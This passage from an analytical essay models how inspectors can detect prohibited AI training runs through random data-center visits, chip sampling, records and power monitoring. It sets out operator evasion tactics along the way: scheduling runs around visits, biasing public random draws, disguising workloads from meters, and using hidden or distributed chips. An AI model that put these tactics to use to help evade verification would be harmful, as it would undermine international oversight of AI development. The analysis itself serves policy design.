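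The owner keeps the training data, settings and intermediate versions of the model, and has to show that they lead to the saved fingerprint. The inspector checks the chip's serial number to confirm the owner still has it, and looks for tampering. Reading the logs remotely would not be enough, because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections. But most ways of doing so leave damage that an inspector could see.

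A fingerprint from before the run reached the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped the run there. Shavit's rule therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. To get the same guarantee for runs at the limit, an inspector has to look for runs half as large, which takes twice as many checks.

Today's chips don't provide such records. Saleh K. (2026) notes in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that current GPUs, the most common AI chips, reveal little trustworthy information about their use and that a well-funded adversary can modify them. Shavit also had no reliable way to tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the owner lets the inspector monitor.

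### How many visits a year

Travelling to a data center costs much more than checking one more chip there, so inspectors will check many chips on each visit. If 5% of the chips at the site are working on the run, a sample of 45 chips will find it with probability 0.9.

Let the inspector draw lots every day, independently of past visits, so that the average is v visits a year. A run of T days then escapes with probability

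(1 − 0.9v/365)ᵀ.

Detecting a 60-day run with 90% probability takes 15.3 visits a year. The rate is this high because visits drawn independently sometimes leave long gaps. Even with 15 visits a year, about 8% of 60-day periods contain no visit.

Seven evenly spaced visits would leave gaps of 52 days, so at least one would fall within every 60-day run. But an operator who knew the dates could switch the chips to permitted work on the day of a visit and resume the run afterwards.

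The inspector could also visit on one random day in every 40-day period, about nine times a year. If the inspectee cannot see the visits, this detects at least 89% of 60-day runs. But an inspectee that sees a visit on the first day of a period knows that no other visit will come in the remaining 39 days. If it starts a 60-day run the next day, only 21 days of the run fall in the next period, and the detection probability is 47%. Deciding at random each day whether to visit, independently of earlier visits, requires six more visits a year but never gives the inspectee a day that it knows is safe.

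Deterrence takes far fewer visits than near-certain detection. If the penalty is three times the gain, the deterrence threshold is 25%, and 1.9 visits a year are enough. If the penalty only equals the gain, the inspector needs 4.7 visits a year. The inspector also needs 4.7 if the penalty is three times the gain but other governments impose it for only half of the violations discovered, assuming that an unpunished violator keeps its gain.

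Longer runs also take fewer visits a year to detect. Epoch AI finds that training times for leading language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Detecting a nine-month run with 90% probability takes 3.4 visits a year, whereas detecting a 30-day run takes 30.

An inspectee can therefore gain by finishing the run faster, which did not help it when the checks were spread evenly over the run. If it uses twice as many chips, the run takes 30 days instead of 60 and occupies 10% of the chips instead of 5%. A visit during the run that checks 45 chips then detects it 99% of the time instead of 90%. This small increase hardly makes up for the halved time, so the inspector needs 27 visits a year instead of 15.

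### Records instead of visits

Trustworthy records would make such haste much less useful. If each chip keeps its records for 180 days after a run ends, a visit on any of 240 days can detect a 60-day run. A 90% chance of detection then takes 3.9 visits a year instead of 15.3. For the 25% threshold, one visit every two years is enough.

With such records, fixed dates do even better. Two visits a year at regular intervals leave no gap longer than 183 days, so at least one takes place while the evidence still exists and gives the inspector a 0.9 probability of finding the run. This agrees with the earlier result that fixed dates work well against violations that stay visible. The inspector must still choose the chips at random.

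But records do not help the inspector find the run sooner. With 3.9 random visits a year, the inspector has a 44% chance of finding the run before it ends and a 25% chance of finding it in the first 30 days. With 15.3 visits a year, these chances are 90% and 68%.

Late discovery can be enough to deter a company that would face a heavy fine whenever inspectors discovered the violation. It is much less useful if the AI model itself is the danger because, as Shavit points out, the owner of a finished model can copy it undetectably. In Gan's model of a pause, discovery after the follower has caught up brings no penalty, so keeping records for longer than the catch-up time would not add to deterrence.

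According to Gan, limiting a secret programme's chance of success to β requires a discovery rate of at least ln(1/β) divided by the time in which a discovery is still useful. In his example, that time is 12 months at the start of the pause and 5.7 months two years later. If each visit would expose the programme with probability 0.9, deterrence requires one visit every 28 months at the start and one every 13 or 14 months after two years. Holding the chance of success to 10% requires 2.6 visits a year at the start and 5.3 after two years.

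Gan also subtracts the time a government needs to respond. If checking the logs and stopping a 60-day run takes 20 days, only visits in the first 40 days come early enough, so a 90% chance of detecting the run in time requires 23 visits a year instead of 15.

### How many chips to check on each visit

Suppose that a visit costs as much as checking 100 chips. If the inspector checks n chips each time and a share φ of them belongs to the run, a visit finds it with probability 1 − (1 − φ)ⁿ and costs 100 + n. The best sample size gives the highest value of

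(1 − (1 − φ)ⁿ)/(100 + n).

The formula gives a sample size of about 40 chips if 5% belong to the run and about 115 if 1% do. It does not depend on the budget, so an inspector with twice the money should make twice as many visits with the same sample size. At a share of 5%, going from 40 chips to 80 raises the chance that a visit finds the run from 87% to 98%, but makes each visit 29% more expensive.

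At a share of 1%, a visit using the best sample size finds the run only 69% of the time, and 90% detection takes 20 visits a year. Checking 40 chips per visit would take 42 visits and cost 35% more in total. Larger samples are better when travel is expensive. If a visit cost as much as checking 1,000 chips, the best sample at this share would be about 260 chips.

The inspector does not know the share in advance, but can plan for the smallest run that breaks the rule. The next table shows this plan for a fleet the size of OpenAI's and a 60-day run. It assumes, for illustration, that each visit costs as much as 100 checks and can reach any chip in the fleet, that every check on a chip from the run succeeds, and that the target is 90% detection.

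| Limit | Chips in the run | Share of the fleet | Chips per visit | Visits a year | Chips checked a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 193,000 | 11% | 23 | 15 | 340 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 19,300 | 1.1% | 110 | 20 | 2,100 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,930 | 0.11% | 390 | 39 | 15,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 193 | 0.011% | 1,300 | 102 | 133,000 |

At the two higher limits, a small team could do the inspections. At the lowest limit, inspectors would visit about twice a week and check 1,300 chips each time, which is close to the permanent presence that several proposals already recommend.

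### Who draws the sample

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends short-notice visits at random times, in which the inspectors name a random sample of chips by their identifiers and the operator gives access to them. A rival government may suspect that the inspectors are deliberately picking the chips of a secret project. If the operator draws the sample instead, the inspectors have reason to suspect that it is not random.

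Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, offer a method that would satisfy both. They designed it for data such as private test questions for AI models, but it could also work for a register of chips or logs. The owner computes a digital fingerprint of each item on its list and registers the fingerprints with several independent servers. A random number generated after registration then determines the sample. It comes from a public network that emits a new number every three seconds, a modern form of the roulette wheel that Maschler imagined. Anyone can repeat the calculation later.

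Karamuk and colleagues give two formulas for the chance that a sample includes a bad item. For a sample of fixed size, the safeguards formula applies. If each item instead enters the sample independently with probability p, and k items are bad, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The two results are usually close, but they differ for small samples. When half of 100 items are bad and the sampling rate is 1%, a fixed sample of one item finds a bad one half the time, while independent selection finds one only 39.5% of the time because it often selects nothing.

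They also calculate the penalty needed at a given sampling rate. The deterrence threshold is a penalty of at least (1 − P)/P times the gain, where P is the detection probability. For a single bad item, the penalty must be 9 times the gain at a sampling rate of 10% and 19 times at 5%. A large training run is easier to deter because it involves many chips. If 10 of 1,000 items are bad and 100 are sampled, the detection probability is 65%, and a penalty of about half the gain is enough.

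The calculation assumes that the owner gets only one draw. But the owner could register the same list five times, in a different order each time, and show the inspectors only the draw that suits it. With 10 bad items among 1,000, its chance of escape would rise from 35% to 88%, and the necessary penalty would rise from half the gain to 7.4 times the gain. With a single bad item, the penalty would have to be 99,999 times the gain.

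To prevent this, both sides agree on a name for the audit in advance, and each server accepts only one list under that name. The inspectors ask each server which list it holds, and an owner that abandons an unfavourable draw fails the audit. This works only if at least one of the required servers is honest.

### Many sites and faulty checks

The calculations so far assume that a visit can reach any chip, but a large company's chips are spread over many sites. Suppose it has 20 equal sites, a run uses 5% of all its chips, and each visit goes to one site at random. If the run occupies 5% of the chips at every site, a visit that checks 45 chips finds it 90% of the time. If the run fills a single site, checking one chip there is enough, but only one visit in 20 goes to that site, so a 90% chance of detection takes 275 visits a year. It takes 69 visits a year if the run is spread over four sites,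 and 28 if it is spread over ten. An inspectee that can choose will therefore put the whole run at one site.

To avoid this, Shavit suggests that the owner could take the selected chips out of their racks and send them to a neutral site, so that one draw covers all 20 data centers. Some owners might prefer this to having inspectors in the building. If inspectors have to travel, they should at least weight the draw by how much a violator could gain at each site, as in a security game. A run that fills a whole site is also the easiest to notice from its power use.

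Checks can fail as well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for repeated audits of a company's data protection. If an auditor inspects m of n controls and recognizes a fault with probability d, the chance of finding a particular fault in c audits is

1 − (1 − dm/n)ᶜ.

If an auditor inspects 8 of 20 controls at random and has a probability d of 0.8 of recognizing a fault in an inspected control, the chance of finding a given fault is 32% in one audit and 69% in three, provided the audits are independent. But if d is 0.8 because the auditor's method can never recognize a fifth of all faults, the chance after three audits is only 63%, and no number of audits will raise it above 80%.

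For AI chips, too, the remedy depends on what fails:

- If checks on single chips fail independently, the inspector can make up for it with a larger sample, as with containers of nuclear material.
- If the failure affects a whole visit, for instance because the inspectors' equipment breaks down half the time, they need about 31 visits a year instead of 15.
- If the operator has a way to forge logs that works half the time and, when it works, fools every inspection, detection can never exceed 50%.

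In the tests of power meters by Kimpson and colleagues, the evidence against 25 of the 200 simulated runs did not grow with time under the best disguise, so this test would not have flagged them however long it continued. The disguise works only when the training cycle has certain rhythms, and an operator who knew the test would choose one of those. The 87% detection rate over a day therefore overstates how often the meter would catch a careful violator.

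But the extra computing this disguise requires would stretch a 60-day run on the same chips to 116 days. The inspector would then need only 8 random visits a year for a 90% chance of detecting the run, so even a meter that the operator can fool may save 7 visits a year.

A newer method measures the current that a single chip draws. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that the method flagged at least 99.9% of short recordings of prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes of training that the operator had mixed with permitted work, usually within seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if alarms continued at that pace, inspectors who measured 40 chips for an hour each would get four or five false alarms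 per visit and would need a second test before accusing anyone.

The method first needs a recording of permitted work to use as a baseline. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor may later miss hidden training while raising no false alarms on permitted work. Inspectors should therefore control the recording as strictly as the later checks.

The next table collects the results, all based on illustrative inputs. Unless otherwise noted in a row, the run lasts 60 days, inspectors visit on independently drawn days, and a visit during the run finds it with probability 0.9.

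| Assumption | Visits a year for 90% detection | Visits a year for 25% detection (penalty three times the gain) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Records last another 180 days | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Response takes 20 days | 23 | 2.9 |
| Run lasts 30 days | 30 | 3.9 |
| Run lasts 116 days to fool a power meter | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| Half of all visits fail, independently | 31 | 3.9 |
| Run fills one of 20 sites, one site per visit | 275 | 35 |
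| Run uses only chips missing from the list | No number is enough | No number is enough |

### Chips missing from the list

Sampling more chips can make up for a partly incomplete list. If an inspectee runs half of its prohibited training on hidden chips, the share of listed chips in the run falls from 5% to about 2.5%, and the inspector can compensate by checking 91 chips per visit instead of 45. But if none of the run's chips are listed, inspectors will never draw one, however often they visit. Drawing the sample in public does not help either. Karamuk and colleagues stress that their method proves the sample is random but does not prove that the owner registered every chip.

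A list of chips is easier to complete than a list of data centers, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could trace most advanced AI chips to their owners but could identify the buildings for only 15% of them, although it looked only for large sites. About a million chips might remain unaccounted for. If one owner could bring them together, they would be enough for ten 60-day runs of Grok 4's size.

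Random visits are a poor way to look for hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors would have to search 9,000 to 27,000 of them to have a 90% chance of finding one hidden cluster.

Still smaller sites can train a model together over the internet. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models an evader who has up to two years and keeps each site within the 16 H100-equivalents that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered. The evader would need two sites and $1.6 million of hardware to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, 34 sites and $31 million to exceed 10²⁵, and 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion to exceed 10²⁶. If the 34 sites were hidden among a million ordinary buildings, inspectors would need about 65,000 searches for a 90% chance of finding at least one, according to the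 safeguards formula. Rahman instead recommends whistleblowers, chip tracking and forensic accounting, and would also require registration of clusters with a large amount of memory. Baker and colleagues' list of measures includes the records of companies that supply data centers and checks for hidden rooms in declared data centers.

An inspectee with both listed and hidden chips will do any prohibited run on whichever chips make discovery less likely. Suppose that a run on hidden chips has a 10% chance of discovery. Going from two visits a year to fifteen raises the chance of detecting a run on listed chips from about 25% to 90%, but the inspectee can still use the hidden chips and face only a 10% chance. It will therefore comply only if the penalty is at least nine times the gain. The inspector would do better to spend the money for the extra thirteen visits on tracing chips.
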